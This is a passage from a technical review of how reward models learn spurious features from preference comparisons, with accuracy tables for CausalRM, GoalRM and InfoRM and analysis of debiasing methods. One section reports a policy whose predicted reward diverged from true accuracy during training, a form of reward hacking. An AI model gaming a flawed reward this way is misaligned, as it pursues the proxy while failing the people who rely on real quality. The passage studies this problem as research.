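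These tests used a 1-billion-parameter language model and no separate reward model. Adding ties (pairs of equal quality) reduced its reliance on the spurious features. With 500 ties chosen for their large score gaps, the model was right on 92.1% of the reversed hotel pairs and 68.4% of the emoji pairs. With 500 ties chosen at random, it was right on 74.6% and 59.3%. The approach also worked for a small separate reward model with artificial inputs, where selecting the ties raised accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points.

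Moya and colleagues trace reliance on a spurious feature to two properties of the data. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or differences in the feature may correlate with differences in something that matters. Collecting more comparisons from the same source changes neither property. A larger model trained on them would learn from data with the same correlations, although better pretrained features might make it less dependent on them.

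### A reward model that separates its features

CausalRM, a method from Yang and colleagues, is designed to remove spurious features without anyone having to specify them. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector $h$. An encoder maps $h$ to two smaller vectors, $z^c$ for causal information and $z^{nc}$ for everything else, and the reward depends only on $z^c$.

Other terms in the training loss also shape this split. A penalty on the amount of information in $z^c$ discourages the encoder from storing more there than it needs. A second network is trained to reconstruct $h$ from both vectors, which stops the encoder from discarding information. A third network is trained to predict the preferred answer from $z^{nc}$ alone, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

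The table shows how the planted phrase affected the accuracy, in percent, of four reward models. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods, and InfoRM also limits the information that reaches the reward.

| Reward model | Original data | Planted phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6 | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1 | 62.2 | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | −1.7 |

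CausalRM clearly did best, but its loss function doesn't explain why, because none of the terms distinguishes a cause of the preference from a correlate. The phrase predicts the label, so the ordinary preference loss rewards the encoder for putting it into $z^c$. Another term makes predictions from $z^{nc}$, the vector for irrelevant features, fail. This pushes the phrase out of $z^{nc}$, even though the phrase belongs there. The information penalty discourages storing the phrase in $z^c$, but whether an answer contains it is a yes-or-no fact that takes little space and predicts a great deal.

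InfoRM achieved 7.4 of the 9.7 points of improvement over the standard model with an information penalty but no separate vector for irrelevant features. The penalty may therefore account for much of the improvement, perhaps by making training favour information that many parts of the answer share. This is a guess. It would be useful to test CausalRM when the planted phrase appears in every preferred answer and no rejected one.

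Accuracy on altered comparisons also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Yang and colleagues trained policies on two sets of maths problems, where the true measure is whether the final answer is correct. The figures are percentages averaged over both sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy on test comparisons | Policy's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9 |
| Standard | 67.9 | 67.8 |
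| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

InfoRM's reward model was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard one, but its policy answered far fewer problems correctly than before training. During training, the predicted reward and the true accuracy diverged sharply. The robots failed in a similar way, but their reward models ordered over 92% of unseen comparisons correctly in the main experiment, whereas an accuracy of 66% would have worried an engineer from the start.

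InfoRM had been less affected by the planted phrase than the standard model in the dialogue task. Evidently, protecting a reward model against one known correlate doesn't protect it against whatever a policy finds in another task.

### What the labels can separate

Tien and colleagues could delete the distractors in the robot tasks because they were separate numbers. Nobody can remove an answer's length without changing its text, so methods for text must either edit whole answers or find the relevant features inside the model's representation of them.

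*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out when the second approach is possible. The first case requires measurements of a spurious attribute $S$, such as length. If changes in $S$ affect the distribution of the spurious features strongly enough, a method can recover the features independent of $S$ and train the reward model on those.

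The guarantee has a drawback because it defines useful features as those independent of $S$. A complete answer is usually longer than an incomplete one, so completeness would depend statistically on length and be classed as spurious, although readers care about it. A reward model that ignored everything related to length might treat a thorough answer and a careless one as equally good.

The second case needs several judges with different habits, but no measured attribute. Suppose one judge responds to features 1 to 4 and another to features 3 to 5. Only features 3 and 4 matter to both. Ng and colleagues prove that a method can recover these shared features under certain conditions, including that each judge's reward is a weighted sum of features. The shared features are the right ones if every judge responds to everything that matters and no spurious feature influences them all. If every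 judge is biased toward long answers, the labels don't distinguish length from quality.

This resembles the gap in the feeding robot's recordings, but the labels differ. The robots' labels came from the true reward, so an irrelevant joint angle could correlate with a label but never cause it. A person, however, may choose an answer *because* it is long or flattering, and a reward model that learns this has described the person's choices correctly. Calling the feature spurious requires a judgment that the person should have chosen differently, or would have after more thought, and comparisons alone can't provide that judgment.

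Even relevant features can be hard to separate. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* reports an experiment in which the true reward is one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, each scored from 0 to 5. The experimenters varied the correlation between the two scores by selecting which pairs to train on, then tested the reward models on similar pairs and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

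| Correlation in training | Accuracy, similar pairs | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on the ordinary test, but by 6.7 on the shifted pairs. Truthfulness and instruction-following both matter here, so the fault lies in how the model weighs them. If it gave them equal weight, it would still rank an answer that scores 4 on both above one that scores 2 on both. But it would also prefer an answer with 4 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following to one with 1 and 4, although the second has the higher true reward (3.25 against 2.5). The correlation in the whole data set from which the experimenters drew these pairs is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary conditions.

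A further complication arises when people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Another experiment in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* simulated some judges who care about helpfulness and others who care about harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, three different reward models all predicted a group's judgments on the other kind with less than 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt helped considerably once some judges saw prompts of the other kind. ReCouPLe likewise depended on contrary evidence from a second task.

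A larger reward model can't get the missing evidence from the comparisons either, but it may have some from pretraining. A language model trained on many short, correct answers may be less likely to treat length as a sign of quality, even if every comparison favors the longer answer. Training reward models of several sizes on the comparisons with the planted phrase would test this. If pretrained knowledge protects against spurious features, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the models grow. But if larger models mainly learn the labels faster, they will also learn the phrase faster.
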